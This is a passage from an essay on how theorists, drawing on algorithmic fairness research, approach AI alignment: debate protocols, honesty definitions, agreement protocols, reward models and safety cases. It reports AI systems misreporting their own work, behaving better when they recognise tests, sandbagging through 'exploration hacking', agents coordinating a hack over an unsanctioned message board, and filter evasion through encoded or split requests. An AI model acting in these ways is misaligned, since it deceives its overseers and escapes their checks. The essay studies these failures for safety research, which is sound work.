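Theorists who turn to alignment can draw on fairness research, and some of them helped produce it. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the subgroup fairness paper and announced FORC, now also studies how people and AI systems can reach agreement. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests, among other approaches, modelling a complicated system as a small program that calls other programs whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It names statistical fairness and differential privacy as areas where this approach has already worked.

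### Who is recruiting theorists

UK AISI's alignment team wants many more theorists to work on alignment, and it thinks the open problems could occupy ten times as many as they do now. It plans to take a proposed alignment method, sketch the safety case a developer would have to make for it, and look for gaps. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The team then funds experts from existing fields to work on the gaps. Its Alignment Project publishes lists of open problems for complexity theorists and learning theorists. Some are narrow, such as whether one factor in a known bound is necessary.

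The theory conference STOC held a three-day workshop in Salt Lake City in June 2026. STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* (2026) says recent progress in generative AI has largely ignored the foundations theorists built. The problems it lists for theorists include how to align AI systems with society's diverse preferences.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, spent two years at OpenAI and now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a theory and alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk for a UK AISI workshop in October 2025, he said he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do about alignment. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team hoped that famous theorems about proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy checker might force a powerful AI system to tell the truth.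 Those theorems apply only to statements already written in mathematics. Aaronson asked how anyone would write down "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggested that this was about 90% of the problem.

In 2011, the fairness theorists left the difficult part, the measure of similarity between people, to others. Most theorems about alignment also take the difficult part as an input, usually in the form of a human judge who is right, a recorded outcome or a utility function.

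### Debate and the arguments nobody can check

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human who could not have answered the question alone picks the winner. Each debater can attack one step of the other's argument, then one step of the reply, until the dispute is small enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the function's author defends it, and the argument narrows until the judge only has to look up which version of a library the software uses.

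"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that x is not prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one, so it has to guess and will usually challenge a true claim. Theorists call this the obfuscated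 arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

Their solution is to let the honest side express uncertainty. A "prover" breaks its claim into parts, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that part. The judge checks only the last claim. In the example, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. A prover that can't find the factor will pick a range without one nine times in ten, and the estimate for that range is only 10 percentage points too high. After another split into ten, the estimate is one point too high. The prover's reward is proportional to the error it exposes, so its reward is close to zero.

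The protocol works only for stable arguments. A way of breaking a claim into parts is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the debaters have agreed to follow the majority. Overturning the conclusion would require a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If the studies split 50 to 49, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof is similarly fragile, because one false step invalidates it.

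Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the prover can answer every part of a stable argument on nearly all questions, then at equilibrium it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a chosen tolerance. Equilibrium here means the prover commits to its best strategy knowing the estimator will respond as well as it can. A false argument loses on average even if it is unstable, so the protocol may reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

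The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced for risk scores. The estimator doesn't have to determine which parts are true, as long as the prover can't distinguish its probabilities from the truth. This is the most direct case so far of a tool from fairness research helping with alignment. The theorem is still a long way from a usable method, because it proves that a good estimator exists but the procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing time to find. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts.

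An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li (whom Aaronson's grant supports) and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic can either show that an argument is too unstable or choose one part to attack. For example, if a debater claims that two thirds of the studies are favourable when most are not, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported, so a critic who checks one supposedly favourable study at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie.

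If an argument has five layers and each claim splits into 99 parts, one debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of exposing the lie. About 4,700 debates would expose it with 99% probability, whereas checking the whole argument would mean examining 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Honesty is the best strategy in this protocol whatever the other debater does, and the guarantee holds for each question individually. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

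These results assume that the human judges the final claim correctly. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) and studied debaters that have to learn how the judge decides. They constructed problems where the debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge never errs, but where k wrong verdicts force on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the system wrong roughly 20% of the time, ignoring a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, the system's error rate would approach 1%. Real questions may be easier than these worst cases.

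### Errors that fall at random and errors a system chooses

The institute hopes to use results like these in an asymptotic guarantee of honesty, a proof that a training process produces an honest system given enough data, time and model capacity. Honesty would be useful even if alignment remained unsolved, because people could ask a system whether a plan was dangerous and believe the answer.

Such a guarantee would usually allow a small error rate ε, and learning theory treats the errors as randomly distributed, like the bank's mispredicted borrowers. UK AISI warns that an advanced system might control where its errors fall. Suppose a system makes ten errors in a million requests, an error rate of 0.001%, and a wrong answer to any of 100 of those requests would be catastrophic. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 0.1%. But a system that can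 recognize the 100 dangerous requests could make all ten errors on them and still satisfy the guarantee.

This gap matters more for alignment than it did for most fairness research, where the model had no aims of its own. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether researchers can limit what a system is able to do when it fails, and whether a system could decline risky requests without becoming useless. It also asks how to tell whether training has come close enough to equilibrium for the theorems to apply. A system might keep training from getting that close through "exploration hacking", withholding its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

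The institute also wants a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, since a system can be honest and wrong. Its first guess is that a system is honest if no small program can query it and tell its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Suppose a system answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 800 right. If a small program can pick out most of the 200 mistakes by asking the system further questions, then the system had information that it didn't use in its answers. If no such program exists, the mistakes count as honest. This definition resembles multicalibration, which rules out errors in any subgroup that a simple program can identify. It has a similar weakness, because a system could hide information from small programs and still pass.

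### Agreement between people and AI systems

Some theorists study cooperation instead of debate. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates must agree, even if they have seen different evidence. Aaronson showed in 2005 that they can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however complicated the world is.

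Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption that the agents start with the same beliefs, since an AI system and its users are unlikely to do so. He considered N agents and M tasks, each with a function that rates every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. He defined the agents as aligned if, for every task, their expected ratings differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. He proved that on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough for two agents to align on one task, where D is the number of possible states. If a state is described by 300 yes-or-no facts, D is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

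That number is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that alignment is hopeless. It shows that a very slow method always works, and it doesn't rule out faster ones. Nayebi's agents also use most of those messages to build a shared set of beliefs, which they might not need.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), which Roth coauthored, avoids this problem by borrowing from fairness research. Each day, a doctor and a model take turns predicting whether a patient will recover, then learn what happened. Each one's predictions have to be calibrated given what the other just predicted. For example, on days when the doctor says 40% and the model replies 70%, about 70% of the patients should recover.

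The proof is much like the one for the multicalibration algorithm. If the model is calibrated and moves the prediction from 40% to 70% on some days, the average squared error on those days falls by 0.3², or 0.09. In general, when the two disagree by more than ε in a round, the squared error on those days falls by more than ε². If they still disagree on more than a fraction δ of days, every round so far must have lowered the average error over all days by more than δε². Since the error starts at 1 or less, the disagreement can last at most 1/(δε²) rounds.

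For a tolerance of 10 percentage points on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is more than any doctor would complete. If the two only have to agree on a treatment, the limit falls to 100, and the tolerance is measured in the doctor's utility. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any model satisfy the calibration condition. They can't make the doctor satisfy it, although it requires much less of her than perfect rationality. Both parties also have to report what they believe, and they have to learn the outcome every day. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient recovered, but there may never be a record of whether an AI system's economic plan was what people really wanted.

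### Competition between misaligned systems

Roth and his coauthors then dropped the assumption of cooperation. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can do well when every available AI system has the wrong goals. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ be the utility of AI provider i. The market is approximately aligned if there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

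|Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The providers may all be biased, provided that their biases nearly cancel in some weighted average.

Suppose two drug companies each offer a medical AI system. Each company's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.1 if the doctor prescribes its own drug or minus 0.1 if she prescribes its rival's, so the average of the two companies' utilities is the patient's benefit. Suppose also that when both systems withhold information, the doctor always prescribes company A's drug and patients get an average benefit of 0.60. Company A then has a utility of 0.70 and company B has 0.50. If either system told the doctor everything, she would prescribe each drug half the time, patients would get 0.65, and both companies would have 0.65. Company A would rather both systems withheld information, but this is not an equilibrium because company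 B gains if its system discloses everything.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. If full disclosure would help the user by more than 2ε, it would raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider would gain from it. At every equilibrium, the user therefore does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system, provided that such a system could teach her the best action and that she would take it no matter who taught her. Other versions of the theorem weaken these conditions, including one in which the user tests all the systems and then deals only with the best.

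The theorem depends mostly on market alignment. If every provider wants users to spend more time talking to its system, that bias remains in any average of their goals, and the theorem guarantees the user very little. The same is true if all the systems acquire the same hidden goal because their developers trained them in similar ways. The theorem also assumes that providers commit to how their systems will behave and do not collude.

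Collina and colleagues used language models to test market alignment. They wrote one prompt to represent a person's values, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting ratings of 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than the best single version did. They found the same with film ratings and with real answers to opinion polls. The polls are stronger evidence, because rephrasings of one prompt produce ratings that vary around the original's almost by design. But the researchers chose the weights using the person's own ratings, so the tests show only that a good average exists. In their simulations of a simplified version of the competition, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts.

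### Whose preferences a reward model follows

The work described so far considers only one user. The STOC workshop also lists social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences, as a source of practical tools for AI. It applies to a common way of training language models, in which raters compare pairs of answers and a developer fits a reward model to their choices. The standard formula gives each answer i a score rᵢ and predicts that it beats answer j with probability 1/(1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

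Suppose five raters compare three answers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | A | B | C |
| Two raters | B | C | A |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, by three votes to two in each case, but the fitted scores put B first. The best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so if raters compare every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. B has seven wins (two against A and five against C), while A has six. The reward model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters prefer B to A.

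If the developer removed C, A would come first. The method therefore violates two conditions that look reasonable: an answer that beats every other by majority vote should win, and the ranking of two answers should not depend on a third. The result is still defensible, because no rater ranks B last and two rank A last. The developer has chosen between these views, perhaps without noticing, by using a standard formula.

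Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no formula for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can satisfy three reasonable conditions together: it always respects unanimous preferences, it ranks each pair of options based only on how individuals rank that pair, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. The theorem assumes that the formula must work for every possible set of individual rankings and use only those rankings.

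The conflict weakens when people mostly agree. Majority voting satisfies all three of Arrow's conditions, but it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single rater's ranking can agree with at most two of these results, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%, and at least one is no larger than two thirds. If more than two thirds of raters agree on every pair, a cycle of three answers is therefore impossible, and above three quarters, so is a cycle of four. Developers can expect less trouble with requests for working code than with political questions, where disagreement is greatest.

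### Whether an impossibility survives approximation

The incompatibility theorem for risk scores also holds in an approximate form. Claims that alignment is impossible should have to pass the same test.

Some of these claims fail that test. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it will ever produce a harmful output. But a developer doesn't need to decide this for every program. A checker that approves a system only when it has a proof of safety, and otherwise returns "unsure", never approves a harmful one. Such a checker might approve nothing useful, but that depends on the particular systems it checks and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

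Nayebi's work does better on this test because his definition of agreement already allows for errors. Besides his upper bound, he proved that some sets of tasks require on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits of communication, no matter how clever the agents are. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) concludes from this that aligning AI systems to "all human values" is intractable and that developers should choose small sets of objectives.

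For two agents, the bound is about log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits per task. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, that is under six bits, so a thousand tasks need about 700 bytes, roughly a paragraph of text, and a million tasks need about as much as a book. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only when the number of tasks is exponentially large, as it would be if every situation had its own separate objective. Nayebi's proof also uses unrelated tasks, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. Human values are probably more connected than that. Someone who learns that a user hates being lied to about money can guess how she feels about being lied to about her health.

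The factor of N² is also doubtful. Nayebi gets it by adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. In his example the agents have to agree on the sum of their private numbers, so they could pass a running total from one to the next and then announce the result. The total communication would then grow only slightly faster than N. This objection doesn't affect the dependence on the number of tasks.

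The 2026 slides add a lower bound that also depends on the number of states, for a narrower class of protocols. They also claim that reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its measure of success, is inevitable when the state space is large and the agents have limited computing power. Nayebi recommends focusing on the situations where safety matters most and on a few widely shared values, such as keeping humans in control. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to decide which situations and values to choose.

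### Watermarking

Aaronson's best-known work on AI safety is a way to watermark text so that someone with a secret key can tell whether a particular model wrote it. A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the largest r^(1/p). The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and the model still chooses each word with probability p, so the quality of the text doesn't change.

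The person with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that the chosen words have unusually high ones. For instance, when two words are equally likely, the one with the larger number is chosen, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3 instead of 1/2. After 200 such choices, chance is no longer a believable explanation for the higher average.

Formalization worked well here because the goal was easy to state, which was to make the text detectable without changing the probabilities. But Aaronson reports that OpenAI never deployed the method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor. He says Google DeepMind uses an extremely similar method in its Gemini models, as part of a system called SynthID, but people have to apply for the detection tool and few have received it. OpenAI's reasons were commercial, as were Meta's for adopting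 multicalibration.

The watermark is also easy to remove. A student can ask for an essay in French and run it through a translation program, which replaces the marked words and keeps the ideas. Theorists are now trying to watermark the ideas themselves, so they first have to define when two texts express the same idea.

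## Where alignment resembles fairness, where it differs, and what follows

Researchers have compared fairness and alignment since at least 2018, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* treated fairness as one part of alignment. If an employer wants software to pick applicants by ability rather than by race, and it does something else, the software's objective differs from the employer's. The paper also likened an AI system's objective to a contract. A farmer who agrees to deliver peas is not really promising to deliver them after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, even if the contract never mentions hurricanes, because law and custom supply the missing terms. An AI system has no such help unless its designers find a way to provide it, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected mistakes in specifying objectives to be "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

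Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, called biased algorithms a case of "social value misalignment". They pointed out that technical work on alignment mostly dealt with one person and one AI system, whereas fairness research had always dealt with many people at once. When a system learns values by watching people, someone has to decide which people it learns from and what to do about their prejudices, a problem fairness researchers already knew well. In one experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. People in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. A car that learned this preference would act as those people wanted, but few philosophers would call it fair.

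In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) thought that fairness researchers had built their mathematics around a fear of inequality, and AI safety researchers around a fear of extinction. Fairness researchers regularly argued with sociologists and lawyers, while AI safety researchers worked in the most general terms and had no independent conference. The two communities have since moved closer together. In April 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR held a workshop on both subjects, Tang, Ganesh and colleagues' *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*.

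### Five predictions

These comparisons explain what the two fields have in common, but to learn more from the history of fairness research, we have to use it to make predictions about alignment that could turn out to be wrong. Fairness theorists proved their incompatibility theorems about five years after their first definition of fairness, so 2031 is a reasonable date to check most of those predictions.

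| Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Theorists write definitions of alignment faster than anyone can choose among them. | Most new theorems use one definition, as many privacy theorems use differential privacy. |
| Theorists soon prove that reasonable demands on AI systems conflict, without settling which demand should give way. | Developers meet the conflicting demands so closely that nobody has to choose. |
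| Researchers prefer problems they can solve to problems that cause harm. | Theory papers mostly study the causes that investigators find behind real incidents. |
| The tools find more use outside alignment than in it. | Ten years from now, most users of these tools are trying to make AI systems safe. |
| Developers get certificates that are poor guides to what their systems do. | Systems with better certificates cause fewer incidents, or developers give up profitable releases because of bad ones. |

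The first prediction already looks right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes several recent experiments on groups of AI agents. One counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Another measured how well the agents' solutions followed the ethical principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. An agent whose default opinion was unethical could pass the first test and fail the second, so we can infer little about one result from the other.

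Impossibility results have also appeared early in alignment, but most are weaker than the ones about risk scores. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reports that a researcher named Yao proved five of them, including that the set of safe policies has measure zero. Roughly, this means that a policy drawn at random would have no chance of being safe. It does not show that safe policies are hard to find, because developers do not choose policies at random. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 1/2, yet anyone can write down 1/2. Großmann cites Ayushi Agarwal's proof that checking a neural network's alignment on every possible input is NP-hard, but acknowledges that this is a worst-case result. The theorem about risk scores, by contrast, covers every imperfect score when base rates differ, and it concerns demands that people were actually making.

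A closer match is a game-theoretic result that Großmann attributes to Mattsson and colleagues. If an AI system cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about the same lock. The public wants the system to help the locksmith and refuse the burglar, but the theorem doesn't determine how much help the locksmith should lose in order to hinder the burglar.

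On the third prediction, Narayanan thinks computer scientists took up fairness partly because it let them set aside the organization around an algorithm and work on a clean technical problem. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a similar complaint about "intent alignment", which Paul Christiano defined in 2018 as an AI system trying to do what a human wants. The definition makes the problem easier by assuming that the human's intention is clear and that nobody objects to it. The essay adds that training a model on human ratings is also a very good way to build a product people will buy. The warning is fair, but a profitable method can also be useful for safety. UK AISI tries to choose problems by need, by sketching a safety case and looking for gaps, so the prediction could still fail.

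The fourth prediction has some early support, because fairness researchers' tools are moving into alignment. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) learns a similarity measure from people's answers to questions of the form "Is Ann more like Ben or Carl?" Dwork and colleagues left this measure to others in 2011. The paper also recommends its algorithm for training language models on human feedback. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, proposes correcting for raters' prejudices when training a reward model. If raters mark down good answers written in a minority dialect, the correction would raise those answers' scores, but the model would then follow its raters less closely. The thesis leaves this trade-off as an open problem. It is too early to tell whether the tools theorists invent for alignment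 will spread in the same way.

### Differences that change the odds

Honesty may be easier to define than fairness. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was not always honest about what it had done. If an agent reports running 40 tests and the log shows 12, the report is false whatever anyone's values, whereas no log can show that a loan decision was fair. Theorists might therefore agree on a definition of honesty, which would count against the first prediction. Omissions are harder to settle, because if an agent changes 3,000 files and its summary mentions 20, someone has to judge whether the user needed to hear about the rest. An honest system can also have bad goals, so agreement on honesty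 would leave most of alignment undefined.

Another difference is that an AI system may fail strategically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if its stated objective differs from what people want, since the system and the people then work against each other to some extent. A "strongly strategic" system might rewrite its own objective or manipulate people. A biased résumé screener is at most weakly strategic and doesn't behave better when audited, but a language model might. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on descriptions of how such tests work. Such behavior makes misleading certificates more likely than they were in fairness. But the problem also suits theorists, because cryptographers have spent decades proving guarantees against opponents who look for the worst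 case.

A few laboratories build the most capable systems, whereas researchers in New York had to search hundreds of employers' websites. This concentration makes it easier to put a theorem into practice and for a regulator to find out who is responsible. But the laboratories hold most of the data and can keep bad results private, as employers did in New York. Concentration therefore weakens the fifth prediction only if outsiders can inspect the systems. It probably strengthens the third prediction, because the laboratories also employ many of the researchers and need products to sell.

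Theorists have also come to alignment late. Their first fairness paper appeared before that field had a regular workshop, but alignment already has training methods, benchmarks and a record of incidents. Researchers can test a new definition immediately, so a poor one should fail sooner, which weakens the first and third predictions. But companies with working methods have less reason to wait for a proof, and OpenAI didn't deploy Aaronson's watermark even though it was ready to use. Theorists may therefore have less influence on alignment than on fairness.

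Finally, some errors may be irreversible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Similarly, in fairness, journalists found biased tools and the owners sometimes fixed them. Relying on later fixes works only if people can still correct the system after its first serious mistake.

Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by experience. If a system completes *n* similar tasks without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the risk per task is below about 3/*n*. Three million tasks without a disaster would support a claim that the risk is below one in a million. At ten million tasks a day, a risk of one in a million would still mean about ten disasters a day. A bad certificate could go unnoticed for a long time, and the first evidence against it might be a catastrophe. This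 is a good argument for proofs, which can rule out an event before it happens if their premises are true.

### The five traps in alignment proofs

Andrus and colleagues applied the five abstraction traps to AI safety in 2021, before theorists had proved most of the current results. One of these, the framing trap, concerns what counts as the system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the agents to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

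A theorist could add the other agents to the model, but a proof about one agent might not extend to a group. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose". He cites an experiment in which organizations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. He admits that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so the experiment doesn't prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. Some cryptographic protocols stay secure when combined, which suggests that similar theorems about alignment may be possible under strict conditions.

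Language models make the portability trap harder to avoid than risk scores do, because their makers intend people to use them everywhere. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, found inherent difficulties in applying several technical definitions of fairness to such models. Equalized odds, for instance, needs a yes-or-no prediction and a recorded outcome, but a conversation about changing careers has neither. Alignment theorems likewise have premises that hold only in some settings. For example, a human judge can reliably check which version of a software library a program uses but may be wrong about an economic plan.

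A premise can also become false without any change to the AI system. In one of Großmann's examples, a system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to depend on a similar interaction. The same help could then contribute to a weapon.

A definition of alignment falls into the formalism trap if it omits part of what people mean by alignment. Andrus and colleagues suggest that people may judge a system's reliability more by how predictable it is than by whether anyone has formally verified its safety. Suppose one medical system errs in 1% of cases, at random, and another errs in 3%, all involving the same rare drug. A nurse might reasonably prefer the second, because she knows when to check its answers. If she compared only proven bounds on their error rates, she would choose the first.

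Formalization can also help make misalignment testable. Großmann complains that testing is impossible when people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" after it happens. He recommends fixing the target in advance, just as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time, and a written definition does this. Someone still has to choose the target. Some philosophers propose a fair process for choosing it, but *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that people who agree on a procedure can still face other sources of misalignment.

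The ripple effect trap is especially awkward for alignment because a system can change the values by which people judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Suppose 30% of users object when an AI assistant spends their money without asking. A year later, people are used to it and only 10% object. The assistant's approval has risen from 70% to 90%, although its behaviour is the same. The agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues measure success by the user's utility, so using them here would require another assumption about which year's utility counts.

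An alignment proof could also lead developers into the solutionism trap. A theorem showing that weak judges can supervise a much more capable system might make a developer more willing to build such a system. The theorem would be relevant to whether the developer could control the system, but the public might have other reasons not to want the system built.

### When an adversary chooses the failures

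Multicalibration began with the observation that a score can be right on average and badly wrong for some group. The same can happen with safety. A system might refuse 99.9% of harmful requests, but if all its failures involve one kind of weapon, it may offer little protection against people who want that weapon.

The standard multicalibration guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the data. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for a weakness and using it repeatedly. Suppose a system always fails on one odd type of request, which makes up 100 of every million requests. Its failure rate from this weakness is 0.01% in ordinary use, but 100% for an attacker who sends only that type of request.

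To catch the problem beforehand, an auditor has to examine subgroups as small as 0.01% of requests. This takes a lot of work but is possible. If she corrects only errors above 50 percentage points, the algorithm makes at most 40,000 corrections, by the bound of 1/(γα²). She would also need about a million labelled requests to see 100 examples of the weakness. Her collection of subgroups must also include one that roughly matches the weakness.

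Sometimes no usable collection will include such a subgroup. Großmann reports a 2026 proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. For example, a harmful request might be written in a code that the model can decode but the filter cannot. Any subgroup that an efficient program can define will then contain about the same share of the harmful prompts as of the benign ones. The failures stay diluted in every such subgroup, so the model could pass a multicalibration audit and still fail on every harmful prompt. Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum, who worked on the proof, had also helped to introduce multicalibration. The result concerns specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that real attackers can evade every filter.

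Theorists have versions of multicalibration for predictions that arrive one at a time, even when an adversary chooses each case. But the algorithm has to learn the outcome after every prediction, and its guarantee covers only the average over a long run. A lender can tolerate early mistakes if the long-run average is good, but if an AI system helps someone make a weapon, its developer cannot make up for that with good answers later.

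Attackers can also spread a failure across several requests. Großmann cites research showing that individually safe answers can reveal harmful information when combined, so no single request need belong to a bad subgroup. The auditor would have to group requests by user, and an attacker could get around that by opening several accounts.

Developers can use the basic idea even where the algorithm gives no guarantee. They can report both a system's average failure rate and its failure rate on the worst type of request they have found, and pay outsiders to look for a worse one. The original method may work quite well when the system is not trying to hide its failures, as with an honest medical assistant that gives poor advice about rare diseases.

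### From bias audits to safety cases

Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

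Several of OpenAI's guidelines address strategic behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers would track whether a model recognizes tests and set thresholds for blocking it. They would also keep records that an agent cannot alter and use monitors that can automatically pause a training run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a system could satisfy them and still cause harm after release.

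A safety case avoids the worst weakness of New York's bias audits, which is that a tool that scores applicants at random can pass them. Whoever writes a safety case has to explain why a system is safe enough for a stated use, and random behaviour would be hard to defend. But the writer also chooses which dangers to discuss, and could prove that a sandbox holds one agent securely without considering what several agents might do together. Two safety cases are also harder to compare than two audits because they may have no measure in common, whereas an impact ratio of 0.75 means the same thing in both audits.

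New York required an independent auditor, though the employer paid the auditor, who often lacked data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviewers probably have much better access than New York's auditors did, but they are less independent.

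OpenAI's reviews seem to have consequences. It has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas New York's law set no ratio that an employer had to meet. This is the best evidence so far against the fifth prediction, but it is limited. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. It is also unclear whether a safety case played any part in the decision. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a model that customers wanted but that failed its review.

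Thezvi thought OpenAI's proposal would be a large improvement on current practice if the company fully carried it out, but he wasn't sure it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could become the equivalent of the professional code that outlasted the testing researchers' definitions of fairness. If it published each safety case and recorded incidents, outsiders could check whether the cases had anticipated what went wrong. If 15 of the first 20 incidents involved dangers that no safety case had mentioned, the fifth prediction would look right after all.
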